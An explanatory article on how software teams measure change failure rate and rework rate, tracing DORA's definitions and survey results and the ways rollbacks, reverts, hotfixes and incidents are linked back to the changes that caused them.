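# Change failure rate and rollback metrics in industrial software delivery

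## How a software change reaches users and how it is undone

Change failure rate is the share of software deployments that degrade a live service and need repair. A deployment puts a new version of the software into live use. Companies that run websites, apps and cloud services track this rate along with counts of returns to an earlier version, undone code edits, recorded outages and unplanned repairs. Managers use the numbers to judge whether a team can change its software often without breaking it. The records behind these numbers could also help train AI models that write code, because they contain some evidence of which edits failed in live use.

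All of these counts depend on the records that people and tools leave when something goes wrong, and different repairs leave different records in different places. One change to an online shop can illustrate most of them.

### From commit to full release

Suppose the shop wants customers to be able to split a payment between a gift card and a bank card. A developer edits the checkout page's code and saves the edit as a commit, an entry in the code's history that records the edit, its author, the time and a short message. The developer then proposes adding the edit, which often spans several commits, to the main copy of the code. This proposal is a change, which many programmers call a pull request and Meta's engineers call a diff.

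Automated tests run on the change first. The smallest kind, a unit test, runs one piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the correct answer. For example, a test might check that a $30 gift card applied to a $50 basket leaves $20 to charge to the bank card. A colleague also reviews the change. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes this review at Meta as a loop in which reviewers suggest improvements and the developer revises the change until the reviewers approve or reject it. An approved change is then merged, which means it is added to the main copy of the code.

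Customers still see the old page until a build system turns the merged code into a package that servers can run and a deployment installs it. A deployment may contain one change or many. After Facebook (now Meta) reorganized its releases in April 2017, its website received tens to hundreds of changes every few hours, according to Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale*. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Meta's deployment tool, reports that 55% of the company's pipelines for services in containers (isolated packages of software) deployed every change as soon as it passed its tests. Another 42% deployed automatically on a fixed schedule, mostly daily or weekly. Batch size matters when counting failures because a bad change produces one failed deployment whether it ships alone or with ninety-nine good ones.

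Careful teams release a new version gradually. In a canary release, they first deploy it to a small share of machines or users and watch how it performs. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, so that 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all requests fail. The rest of the traffic stays on the old version and serves as a control group. If the canary's error rate is too far above the control's, the guide recommends pausing the release and returning to the old version.

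Changes to Facebook's website went first to employees, then to 2% of live traffic, then to everyone. The tool that Grubic and colleagues describe monitors this kind of staged release automatically. After each stage, it waits a set period for data to accumulate, then compares figures such as errors, response times and processor load with limits that the service's owners chose. A limit can be absolute (processor use above 90%), relative to machines still on the old version (10% above theirs), or relative to the level when the deployment began. By default, the tool returns the service to the earlier version after one failed check.

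Such checks are good at catching faults that many users hit quickly. The shop's new code has a rarer fault that affects split payments. It deducts money from the gift card, and then the bank payment fails. Suppose one order in 200 uses a split payment. If the shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and routes 2% of them to the canary for one hour, the canary handles 200 orders and about one fails. Mistyped card numbers alone would cause more failures than that, so the canary passes. The new version then goes to every server, and about 50 customers an hour lose gift-card money.

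The shop could also have separated deployment from release with a feature flag, a switch that turns part of the software on or off without a deployment. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes code that contains both the old path and the new one, and checks a stored setting when a customer arrives to decide which to run. The team can deploy the split-payment code with the flag off, then turn it on for staff, then for a random 1% of customers, and then for all customers. The 1% step is also a canary release, but it selects a share of users rather than machines.

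### Four ways out

By the afternoon, customers have complained to the shop's support desk about missing gift-card money. The team has up to four ways to stop the damage.

The bluntest way to undo a change is a rollback, which returns the live system to an earlier version. In CodeDeploy, a deployment tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a rollback is a new deployment of old software, with its own ID, according to AWS's *Redeploy and roll back a deployment with CodeDeploy*. The tool can start one automatically when a deployment fails or a monitored metric crosses a threshold. The record then has a field for the ID of the deployment that triggered the rollback, which AWS's *RollbackInfo* defines as one that failed, or that someone stopped, while it was underway. The shop's deployment finished hours ago without an error, so its engineers would have to roll back manually by creating a new deployment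 of the older version. The log might then contain nothing linking the two deployments.

A rollback also takes out every other change in the same deployment, and it does not repair data. The gift-card balances stay wrong. (CodeDeploy removes the files it installed, but it makes no attempt to undo whatever the earlier deployment's scripts did.)

Grubic and colleagues use the word "revert" for this step. More commonly, a revert is a new commit that undoes an earlier one. Git, the standard tool for keeping code history, has a command for this, and the resulting commit normally carries an automatic message identifying the commit it reversed. The revert doesn't affect customers until it has gone through tests, merge and deployment. Teams often need one even after a rollback, because the main copy of the code still contains the fault and the next routine deployment would bring it back. A developer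 can also undo an edit by hand and write a message that doesn't include the word "revert", in which case a search of the history for that word will miss the change.

If the team put split payments behind a flag, someone can switch the flag off. The faulty code stays on every server but stops running, and the other changes in the deployment stay live. AWS's *Implement change* lists flags among ways to reduce deployment risk, and Facebook's engineers used their own flag system, Gatekeeper, to avoid both rolling back and rushing out a fix. How much of a record this leaves depends on whether the flag system keeps a history of its settings. Teams also switch flags for reasons other than faults. Hodgson mentions an online retailer that could disable non-critical features just before a high-demand product launch.

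The remaining option is to fix forward, which means leaving the faulty change in place and repairing it with another. The shop's developer corrects the handling of the two payments, and the correction goes through the usual release steps. This can be slow. In an example from Google's guide, engineers cannot roll a service back, so they must find the defect, patch it and deploy again while users keep seeing errors, which is likely to prolong the harm. Sometimes there is little choice, for instance when the new version has converted stored data into a form the old version cannot read.

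A hotfix is an urgent, unplanned deployment that repairs a fault in the live system when the repair cannot wait for the next scheduled deployment. *Hot Fixing Software* (2024), a review of the terminology, found that the word is used both for urgent repairs and for repairs to a running system without a restart, and proposed "hot patch" for the second. Whether a repair counts as a hotfix depends partly on the deployment schedule. When Facebook deployed its website three times a day, a critical repair between those deployments needed a special push. Under its later system, most such repairs went out with the next regular release. Hotfixes are hard to identify afterwards. *HotBugs.jar* (2025), a research collection of hotfixes, relies on indirect signs in bug trackers: a report filed soon after a release, a high priority label, and a short time to resolution.

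The traces of the four end up in three separate systems:

| Way out | Deployment log | Code history | Flag system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback | A new deployment of an older version | Nothing | Nothing |
| Revert | An ordinary deployment, once the revert ships | A commit that usually identifies the one it undoes | Nothing |
| Flag switched off | Nothing | Nothing | A changed setting |
| Fix forward | An ordinary deployment, or an off-schedule one for a hotfix | An ordinary commit | Nothing |

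### Incident reports

An incident is a recorded disruption of the live service. An incident report is a separate document that may accompany any of the four repairs or none of them, and someone has to decide whether the problem warrants one. Meta calls its incidents SEVs, for "site events", and Abreu and colleagues give the company's criteria: a product's core function suffers and users have no workaround, many critical complaints arrive about the same issue, or there is an important problem with privacy, security, pricing or billing. An error message on split payments might not qualify on its own, because customers could still pay by bank card alone. Lost gift-card money probably would, because it is a billing problem.

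A useful incident report describes what users experienced, how engineers restored the service and, if they know, what caused the problem. Linking that cause to a particular change is a separate task, and the change can have been made long before the outage. In November 2026, Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, had a day-long outage. *Inside the 24 hours that broke Microsoft* (McLeod, 2026) says that Microsoft's preliminary report traced the outage to a fix rolled out in July, and that the service's failover systems, which move work to other machines when something breaks, spread the problem. Outsiders often see little of such reports. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages that made the news between November 12 and 17. Hochstein found that an executive had posted an abridged version of the Microsoft report, while the full version seemed to be available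 only to customers until somebody apparently posted it on Reddit.

### DORA

The standard delivery metrics come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment). DevOps is the practice of combining the work of writing software with that of running it. DORA is now part of Google Cloud (Flagsmith, *DORA Metrics Explained*) and works mainly by surveying IT professionals every year (Datadog, *How to Use DORA Metrics to Improve Software Delivery*). Its figures therefore rest mostly on what respondents report about their own teams, and much less on deployment logs. The first study, in 2014, began with four measures: how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to get from commit to live use, how long recovery from a failure takes, and the share of deployments that fail. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) traces how the names and definitions changed over the next decade,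 up to the addition in 2024 of a fifth measure, for unplanned repair deployments.

### Reward and Goodhart's law

A reward is a number that training adjusts a model to increase. In one common setup for coding models, the model writes several solutions to a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored better. The score often comes from unit tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version that saves the model's code beside a file of tests, runs the tests for at most three seconds, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. *CodeMidas* (2026) trains a coding agent with rewards from running tests, with no second model acting as judge. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single score leaves things out, because a program can meet its specification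 and still have security flaws or run inefficiently. A failure in live use could also supply a low reward, which would reflect what happened to actual customers. But that reward would arrive later than a test score, which takes seconds. The shop's complaints took hours, and the fix behind Microsoft's outage had been in place for about four months.

A failure rate that a manager sets as a goal is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* gives the example of an order to deploy every application several times a day by the end of the year, which makes teams more likely to game the count.

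## Change failure rate as DORA defines it

The formula is a single fraction:

change failure rate = failed deployments ÷ all deployments

The hardest part of defining change failure rate is deciding what counts as a failure. DORA's latest annual report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), defines a failed deployment as one that requires immediate intervention, probably a rollback or a hotfix. DORA used different wording in the questionnaire behind the report, where it asked people approximately what percentage of "changes to production or releases to users result in degraded service" and then "require remediation". (Production is the live system.) It gave impairment and outage as examples of degraded service, and a hotfix, a rollback, a fix forward and a patch as examples of remediation.

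The report's definition is about deployments, while the question is about changes or releases. If one bad change ships with 99 good ones, the failure rate is 100% per deployment but 1% per change. A team can ignore this distinction only if it deploys each change separately. The two also differ on timing, because the definition covers only deployments that need "immediate" intervention. Microsoft's July fix, which caused damage in November, would count as a failure under the question but arguably not under the definition.

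Respondents also have to decide what counts as degraded service. If a canary fails 1% of requests for ten minutes before the deployment tool automatically rolls it back, engineers will disagree about whether the deployment failed or the safety system worked as intended.

### One month, four failure rates

Suppose a team made 200 deployments in June. It rolled back 10, two of which were serious enough that it also declared incidents. Six other deployments were hotfixes, each repairing a different faulty deployment that the team had left in place. In four more cases, someone used a feature flag to switch off a broken new feature, and the deployment stayed in place.

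| What the team counts as a failure | Failures | Share of all 200 deployments | Share of the 194 that were not hotfixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared incidents | 2 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Rollbacks | 10 | 5% | 5.2% |
| Rollbacks and hotfixes | 16 | 8% | 8.2% |
| Rollbacks, hotfixes and flags switched off | 20 | 10% | 10.3% |

DORA's survey question comes closest to the bottom row, provided users noticed something wrong in all 20 cases. A rollback the team made purely as a precaution would not belong there, nor would a flag someone switched off because the feature sold badly.

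The last column is for a team that leaves hotfixes out of the denominator, reasoning that a repair isn't an attempt to ship anything new. This makes little difference with six hotfixes. But if 60 of the 200 deployments were hotfixes, each still repairing a separate failure, rollbacks and hotfixes together would come to 70 failures, which is 35% of all deployments or 50% of the 140 that aren't hotfixes. The choice therefore matters most for teams with the most failures to repair. It also creates an oddity, because a hotfix that itself causes a failure isn't counted in the denominator.

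Even the 10% depends on assumptions about the records. A hotfix indicates that an earlier deployment failed, so the team has to trace each hotfix to the deployment it repaired. If two of the six hotfixes repaired the same deployment, the total drops to 19 failures and the rate to 9.5%. If one repaired a May deployment, that failure belongs in May's figure. And if the team's tool logs every rollback as a new deployment, as CodeDeploy does, a script that counts log entries will divide by 210 instead of 200.

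Guides to the metric add further variations. Stack Overflow's *The four engineering metrics that will streamline your software delivery* (2021) includes changes that lead to a bug and changes that a team rolls back because they didn't meet customers' expectations, so a feature that works correctly can still count as a failure. Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, describes the rate as the share of incidents, rollbacks and failures out of all deployments. Adding the June team's two incidents to its 10 rollbacks gives 12 failures, or 6%, but counts two deployments twice. One bad deployment can also cause several incidents, so a rate based on incidents could in principle exceed 100%.

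### Why the measure sat apart from the others

In its first study, in 2014, DORA tried to link how well a company runs its technology to how well the company does overall. The researchers expected their four measures to combine into one quantity, which they called IT performance, but only three did. According to Harvey, who leads DORA, change failure rate did not correlate significantly enough with the others to form what statisticians call a single latent construct.

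A latent construct, or factor, is something researchers can't observe directly but infer from measures that rise and fall together. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, so it is reasonable to suppose that one underlying ability drives both marks and to combine them into a single score. Handwriting marks might have little to do with either. A measure's loading is the strength of its relationship to the factor, which on the standard scale runs from −1 to 1. If one factor accounts for everything the measures share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings.

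Suppose, for illustration, that deployment frequency has a loading of 0.8 and lead time 0.7, with both scored so that faster is higher. The correlation between them should then be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is strong for survey data. A measure with a loading of 0.1 would correlate with deployment frequency at only 0.08, so a researcher could infer almost nothing about it from how often a team deploys. DORA therefore left change failure rate out of its 2014 score, which it built from deployment frequency, lead time and recovery time.

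The missing correlation has at least two possible explanations, and it isn't enough to show which is right. How often a team breaks things may be separate from how slow it is, in which case a separate measure is worth having. Or people may be answering the question inaccurately. Most engineers know whether their team deploys daily or monthly, but few keep a running tally of failures, and random error in the answers weakens a measure's correlation with everything else.

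In 2015 DORA moved to two groups of metrics. Deployment frequency and lead time measured throughput, meaning how much change reaches users and how fast, while change failure rate and recovery time measured stability. But DX's *History of DORA* records that in 2019 the researchers again found that change failure rate did not fit cleanly into their construct, and *DORA 2025* (2025), a commentary by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, calls it a consistent outlier.

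DORA next revised recovery time, the metric paired with change failure rate. Until 2023, this metric covered any outage, including one caused by a power failure in a data center. DORA then renamed it "failed deployment recovery time" and limited it to service problems that follow a change. Harvey writes that this brought it statistically closer to the other delivery metrics.

### Rework rate

By 2024, DORA's researchers suspected that change failure rate was a proxy for how much work a team has to redo. To test this, they asked about rework directly. The new measure, rework rate, is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made in response to a problem in production. In *The DORA 4 key metrics become 5*, Fenton (2025) gives the example of three unplanned deployments out of 10, which make a rework rate of 30%.

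Here too the definition and the questionnaire differ. The definition refers to deployments that result from an incident, while the survey asked about unplanned deployments in the past six months made to address a "user-facing bug", which is a much lower threshold. For example, a misspelled product name is a user-facing bug, but very few companies would declare an incident over one.

DORA regrouped its metrics when it added the new measure. Change failure rate and rework rate now make up a factor called instability, and recovery time has moved to throughput. Fenton, who works for the deployment-tool company Octopus Deploy, defends both decisions. Recovery time belongs with speed, Fenton argues, because a team that can release any change quickly can also release a repair quickly, without an emergency procedure. Fenton also considers "instability" a more accurate label than "stability" because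 the two rates measure signs of trouble, and a team with few such signs may still have problems that neither rate detects.

The definitions of change failure rate and rework rate overlap. When a team repairs a bad deployment with a hotfix, that one fault adds a failure to change failure rate and an unplanned deployment to rework rate. This overlap alone would produce some correlation, so the correlation between the two rates is weaker evidence of a common underlying cause than it seems. The rates can still differ. The June team's rework rate is 6 ÷ 200 = 3%, against a change failure rate of 10%, because it dealt with most of its faults by rolling back or switching off a flag. RedMonk expects the opposite pattern in general, with more unplanned deployments than outright failures, presumably because small bugs also prompt repairs.

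Dashboards with five DORA measures may not all contain the same five, so it helps to check before comparing them. DORA added a measure of availability in 2018, then widened it to reliability in 2021 and called it the fifth metric. Harvey now says that calling it the fifth metric was inaccurate, because reliability describes how well a team operates its software, not how well it delivers changes. Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, still lists reliability as the fifth.

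### What respondents reported in 2025

DORA ran its 2025 survey from June 13 to July 21 and heard from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. They chose from seven bands for each rate:

| Band | Change failure rate: respondents | Running total | Rework rate: respondents | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 16.7% | 5.8% | 12.8% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% | 36.2% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
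| 8–16% | 26.0% | 62.2% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 81.6% | 24.7% | 77.3% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% | 94.1% | 15.4% | 92.7% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 100% | 7.3% | 100% |

(The running totals are DORA's own and differ from the sums in places because of rounding.)

The median respondent is in the 8–16% band for both change failure rate and rework rate. Almost 38% of respondents put their change failure rate above 16%, and 5.9% reported that roughly two thirds or more of their releases fail. Rework rates are higher, as RedMonk expected, with about 47% of respondents above 16%.

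These figures are coarse impressions. From 4–8% up to 32–64%, each band is twice as wide as the one below it, so a team that cuts its failure rate from 15% to 9% stays in the same band, while one that goes from 17% to 15% moves to a better one. The table also counts people rather than deployments. An engineer whose company deploys every hour has the same weight as one whose company deploys twice a year, so the table can't be used to calculate what share of deployments worldwide fail.

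Change failure rate is also a coarse measure for teams that rarely deploy. In the same survey, 23.9% of respondents said their organization deploys less than once a month. Such an organization makes at most six deployments in half a year, so its change failure rate for that period is either zero or at least about 17%. DORA's question about change failure rate gave no time window, so some of these respondents may have considered several years of deployments and others only the last release.

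DORA prints the running totals under the heading "Top %", which encourages readers to rank themselves. Such a ranking can mean little, because it depends on which failures a team counts. With the same software, the June team is in the top 8.5% of respondents if it counts only declared incidents (1%), within the top 36.2% if it counts rollbacks (5%), and only within the top 62.2% if it counts everything that DORA's question covers. DORA's report advises readers that the most useful comparison is between the same application now and earlier.

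For years, DORA's reports sorted respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers. Intentionally or not, this encouraged companies to compare themselves by rank, and many set out to become elite. RedMonk, which lists Google among its clients, says that using the tiers as benchmarks was always a mistake. DORA derived the tiers from a new cluster analysis each year, which grouped respondents with similar answers. The thresholds therefore changed with each year's respondents, and a team could change tier without changing anything it did. According to DX, the researchers found no elite cluster in 2022.

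The 2025 report sorts respondents into seven profiles instead of tiers, using throughput, instability and six other measures, including burnout, friction at work and how much of their time people think is well spent. DORA's reason is that delivery metrics show what is happening but not why. Infrequent deployment could come from tangled old code, bureaucracy or exhaustion, and each needs a different remedy. This is a fair point, but the new scheme is harder for a company to apply to itself. RedMonk asks how an ordinary organization can measure friction or burnout consistently, and whether employees will honestly tell their employer that they are becoming less effective.

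### Do speed and stability go together?

DORA has argued since 2015 that teams that release more often do not necessarily break more things. Harvey writes that the metrics are correlated for most teams, with top performers doing well on all five and low performers doing badly. The 2025 report calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth.

There are good reasons the two might go together. Fenton points out that nobody can deploy several times a day by hand. A team that wants to deploy that often has to automate the procedure, which also makes it more repeatable. Harvey adds that small changes are easier to understand and to recover from when they fail.

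The 2025 report's evidence is a set of team profiles. Two groups, "pragmatic performers" and "harmonious high-achievers", each with 20% of respondents, do well on both throughput and instability. Teams with "foundational challenges", 10%, struggle with both. "Stable and methodical" teams, 15%, have reliable systems but below-average throughput, while teams in the "legacy bottleneck", 11%, deliver regular updates on systems that break often. DORA describes the "high impact, low cadence" group, 7%, as having low throughput and high instability, so the group is a poor example for DORA's warning against speed without stability.

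Many respondents in the profiles describe their teams as both fast and stable, so teams don't always have to trade one for the other. But the profiles don't show that a slow team would have fewer failures if it sped up. A company with plenty of money, experienced engineers and a simple product could be fast and stable because of those advantages, with neither quality causing the other. Harvey acknowledges how much the product matters in warning against comparing a mobile app with a mainframe system.

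The survey design makes the correlation harder to interpret. The same person reports both deployment frequency and failure rate in one sitting, as part of a questionnaire of about 150 questions, according to the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins (interviewed in Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*). Someone who is proud of the team may round the failure rate down and the deployment frequency up, while someone who is worn out may do the reverse. A few hundred respondents of each kind would produce a correlation between speed and stability even if there were none in the teams' logs.

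Some of it may also be arithmetic, because the number of deployments is both a measure of speed and the denominator of change failure rate. A team with five failures a month will report 10% if it makes 50 deployments and 5% if it makes 100, although its users experience just as many failures.

DORA's own 2014 statistics also give reason to doubt that pace and failure rate move closely together, because change failure rate did not load on the same factor as the speed measures. Distinct factors can still be correlated, but the result suggests that the link is looser than the word "myth" implies.

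Harvey's main answer to sceptics is that DORA has found the same pattern repeatedly. This rules out a fluke in one year's sample, but not a bias from the shared respondent, which would recur in every survey.

Google Cloud (2025) found that AI use was associated with both higher throughput and higher instability. It explained that more change leads to more instability when a team lacks strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. Harvey told TechTarget that it was no surprise to see throughput improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. On this account, speed and stability go together when teams can catch faults early, but not necessarily otherwise. DORA's conditional claim is more modest than the claim that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth, and it fits the 2025 profiles better.

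### Survey against telemetry

The obvious remedy for unreliable answers is telemetry, data that tools record automatically while people work. CircleCI, which runs builds and tests for other firms, has such data on a very large scale. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that the volume of changes and the stability of delivery rose together in only a small minority of teams, which sounds much worse than DORA's 40%.

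However, the two figures measure different things. DORA compared teams with one another at a single moment, while CircleCI looked for teams that grew. CircleCI's data also comes from an earlier stage of the process. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, covers more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026 and reports that success rates on the main branch (the main copy of the code) had recovered from a five-year low. A workflow on the main branch typically fails because a build or a test fails, often before any customer has seen the fault. A team that writes stricter tests will see more of these failures, but the tests may well make its users safer.

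Telemetry is precise about events that tools can detect, but harm to users is often not one of them. DORA's question is about the right thing, but the answers depend on people's memory and mood. Better logs would not have settled the June team's failure rate either, because its records were complete and still supported four answers.

DORA doesn't require teams to use logs. Harvey advises that connecting several systems to get precise figures may not be worth the initial investment, and that a team might do better to start with a conversation or with the Quick Check, DORA's short self-assessment. This is sensible for a team that wants to know whether things are getting better or worse, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know which change failed.

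DORA has stopped running the survey. In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still suggesting what people could do while they waited for the 2026 edition. In early September 2026, it announced that there would be no survey or report that year, according to Circei, who runs the measurement company Waydev. DORA said it wanted to move faster than an annual cycle allows, and it had already been shifting toward interviews and observation. It is unclear whether the survey will return. Circei calls the decision a pause, while Coelho describes a decision to "no longer run" it.

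DORA therefore last changed its set of metrics in 2024 and last published a distribution of survey answers in 2025. Circei expects vendors, analysts and consultancies to take over benchmarking, and advises readers to discount what vendors, including Waydev, say. Riggins points out that the 2024 and 2025 questions are still public, so a company can at least ask its own engineers the same questions.

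## What a rollback, a revert or an incident says about a change

A failure rate describes a team's deployments as a whole. To judge a single change, someone has to trace a rollback, a revert or an incident report back to the edit that led to it. In this section, a change is harmful if, once every user has it, the live service works worse than it would without it. Rollbacks, reverts and incidents are all evidence of harm, but the evidence is sometimes weak and sometimes points to the wrong change.

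### Hard cases

Suppose a canary check fails and the deployment tool returns a few servers to the old version before any customer notices. The rollback matters little in a count of harm to users, but it is fairly good evidence of a fault in the change, which would have reached everyone if the check had missed it. However, servers also fail for reasons unrelated to the change. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an operating-system update on more than 200 clusters of machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Containers failed after the update, but they had also failed before it because of defective firmware. A check with a fixed limit on faults could have stopped a sound update.

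Rollbacks of large deployments are much weaker evidence about any one change, because most of the changes they remove may be sound. Suppose a team ships 20 changes at a time, each change independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the team rolls back all the deployments that contain a harmful change and no others. It will roll back about 33% of its deployments (1 − 0.98²⁰). After a rollback, the probability that any particular change in the deployment was harmful is 0.02 ÷ 0.33, or about 6%, up from 2%. A later revert is more specific, since developers normally revert only the change they think is at fault.

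When a team fixes forward, repairing a harmful change with a patch instead of reverting it, a search for reverts misses the change and it looks like a success. How often this happens depends on local habit. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has a guideline that developers should prefer rolling back to fixing forward. The lack of a revert is therefore better evidence of a sound change at Google than at a company whose engineers usually fix forward.

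Some faults take months to surface. The July fix that caused Microsoft's November 2026 outage would have counted as a success until the outage. Labellers have to stop waiting at some point, and a change with no recorded failure by then may still cause one later.

Occasionally, two changes work separately but fail together, so neither is faulty on its own. For example, one of the shop's developers might make the discount function return cents instead of dollars and update every page that uses it, while a colleague writes a new page that expects the function to return dollars. Both changes pass their tests, because each developer tested against code that lacked the other's work. Once both are in the main copy, a $5 discount takes $500 off the bill. Reverting either change would fix the problem. Most search methods will identify whichever change the team merged second, although the merge order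 is largely accidental. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that a change can cause no failure in its own service but break another service that relies on it.

### Expert review after an incident

The most careful way to tie a failure to a change is to have people who know the system investigate. Every SEV at Meta goes through a review that identifies its trigger. Abreu and colleagues contrast the resulting labels with those in almost all earlier studies, where researchers worked backwards from the commit that fixed a problem to guess which commit introduced it.

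Amazon's Prime Video has a similar procedure. After an incident, engineers must write a "Correction of Error" report that documents the root cause and links the commits responsible. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) draws its examples of risky commits from these reports. The researchers began with 377 reports that engineers had flagged as change-induced. Teams formatted their reports inconsistently, so the researchers used a language model to extract the references to commits, and experts then checked the links by hand. The researchers kept only the links they were confident about, in 40 software packages, which left 149 risky commits.

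The weakness of this method is that it relies on records that may be missing. At the Dutch bank ING, engineers enter the link between an incident and a change by hand. Kapel, Cruz and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* that these links are often incomplete because people are under pressure to restore the service and have little motivation to fill in forms afterwards. The researchers tried to infer the missing links from features such as shared wording in the change and incident tickets. Their methods did well on historical data, but engineers who judged the newly proposed links found many more false positives.

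Recorded links between changes and incidents can also mislead. On November 6, 2022, the ratio of incident-causing changes to other changes at ING rose from its usual level of about 1% to 13% because of a disaster recovery exercise, in which staff simulate a major incident.

The error rate of expert review is hard to measure because the experts' verdicts are normally the standard for checking every other method. One likely source of error is that outages often have several causes, as Microsoft's did. A reviewer who has to name one change will sometimes pick the most visible contributor.

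### Matching repairs to deployments

Software for measuring delivery usually relies on fixed rules. Datadog's *Change Failure Detection* describes one such set. Datadog treats a deployment as a rollback if its version matches one that the team deployed earlier but differs from the version immediately before it. It then marks as failed the deployment that originally followed the restored version. If a team deploys V1, V2 and V3 and then V1 again, Datadog marks V2. This is correct if V2 introduced the fault and V3 didn't fix it. But if V3 introduced the fault and the team went back two versions to be safe, Datadog wrongly marks V2 and misses V3.

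To detect reverts, Datadog looks for a pull request with a title such as *Revert "Add feature X"* and marks the earlier deployment that contained "Add feature X". It marks no deployment if it cannot find the original pull request, or if the original and its revert shipped in the same deployment.

Hotfixes get a cruder rule. If the word "hotfix" appears in a pull request's label, title or branch name, Datadog by default marks the immediately preceding deployment as failed. Say the shop deploys every hour, ships the gift-card fault at 9 a.m. and releases a hotfix at 12:30 p.m. Datadog will mark the noon deployment. The shop's change failure rate is still right, because one deployment failed and Datadog counted one. But two labels are wrong, since a harmless deployment now counts as a failure and the harmful one as a success. A rule can therefore be good enough for a team's dashboard and useless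 for judging particular changes. (Users can correct the status of a deployment by hand.)

Apache DevLake's *DORA*, the guide to another measurement tool, identifies failed deployments by incidents instead of repairs. DevLake divides the number of deployments with at least one linked incident by the total number of deployments. Two incidents from one deployment count once, so the rate can't exceed 100%. The guide's database query includes only production deployments whose recorded result is "success". If a company's deployment tool logs a canary rollback as an unsuccessful deployment, the query excludes that deployment from both counts.

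Neither guide gives an accuracy figure, and both tools stop at the deployment, which may contain many changes.

When no explicit link connects an incident to a change, the most recent change is usually not the cause. Kapel and colleagues tested 153 pairs of incidents and known causes at ING, and the most recent change was the cause only 9.8% of the time. The IBM study they were replicating had found 30%. Ranking changes by more informative clues, such as whether the same team handled both the change and the incident, raised the figures to 22.2% at ING and 58% at IBM. ING's pace of change probably explains much of the difference. The bank closed about 91,000 changes in six months, roughly 500 a day, so an incident there usually follows many recent changes that could have caused it.

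### Searching for the culprit

If a test reproduces the failure, the standard way to find the commit that caused it is bisection. If one of 64 commits broke the test, an engineer first runs the test on the version halfway through the list. If it passes, the bad commit came later, and if it fails, the bad commit is that one or an earlier one. Each run halves the list, so six runs are enough.

This works only if the test is reliable. Many tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes fail even though nobody has changed the code, for instance because a machine ran out of memory. One false failure sends the search into the wrong half of the commits. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's remedy, an algorithm that tracks the probability that each suspect commit is the culprit and the probability that there is no culprit. The algorithm rules out the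 tested commit and all earlier suspects if the test passes, and raises their probabilities if it fails, but by less if the test is very flaky.

Suppose four suspect changes, A to D, were merged in that order, and a test fails 20% of the time even without a culprit. With no other information, the four suspects and "no culprit" each start at 20%. The test fails at B, which raises A and B to 38% each and lowers C, D and "no culprit" to 8% each. It then passes at A, which rules A out. Bisection would now stop and report B, but the algorithm gives B a probability of only 62.5%, so it continues the search. To reach Google's threshold of 99.99%, the test would have to fail at B six more times in a row.

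Henderson and colleagues compared the methods on about 13,600 broken tests. To determine the correct answers, Google reran the tests many times with and without each suspected commit, and again 17 hours later. About 40% of the failures had no culprit. Google's algorithm was far more accurate than bisection on these false alarms. When there was a culprit, their accuracy was similar, at 97.5% and 96.1%.

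These figures are per broken test, and accuracy per change can be much lower. Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues (2024), in *SafeRevert*, report that Google's search was right for 99.54% of tests, but only 77.37% of the changes it identified as culprits had broken anything. The rates differ because a bad change often breaks many tests, while a change wrongly identified as a culprit is typically linked to only one or a few. For example, if ten bad changes break 100 tests each and the search also wrongly identifies three changes, each from one test, it is right for 1,000 of 1,003 tests but only 10 of 13 changes.

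At that accuracy, automatically reverting every identified culprit would have meant about 300 to 500 reverts a day, of which 20 to 130 would have been wrong. Developers of core libraries had already opted out of earlier automatic systems. So many tests depend on their code that the search wrongly flags their changes more often than most.

Google's existing rule was to revert a change only if at least ten tests implicated it. In a two-week trial on past data, 1.5% of the reverts under this rule were wrong, and it caught 26.3% of the real culprits. A model that also used information such as each test's record of flakiness caught 55.7%, with 0.5% of its reverts wrong. Kondareddy and colleagues later checked by hand more than 250 changes that a newer version had rolled back, and found five that were wrongly blamed. Google can thus make its automatic reverts very reliable evidence of a bad change,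 but only by leaving many bad changes for people to deal with. Because these reverts respond to broken tests, even a correct one doesn't show that the change caused any harm in live use.

Rerunning tests on old versions can take a lot of computing time. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (An, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this. It scores each part of the code that a failing test ran by how suspicious it is, then favours commits that recently changed the most suspicious parts. On SAP HANA, a database with over 10 million lines of code, the method ranked the commit that introduced the bug in its top five for 87% of the test failures studied.

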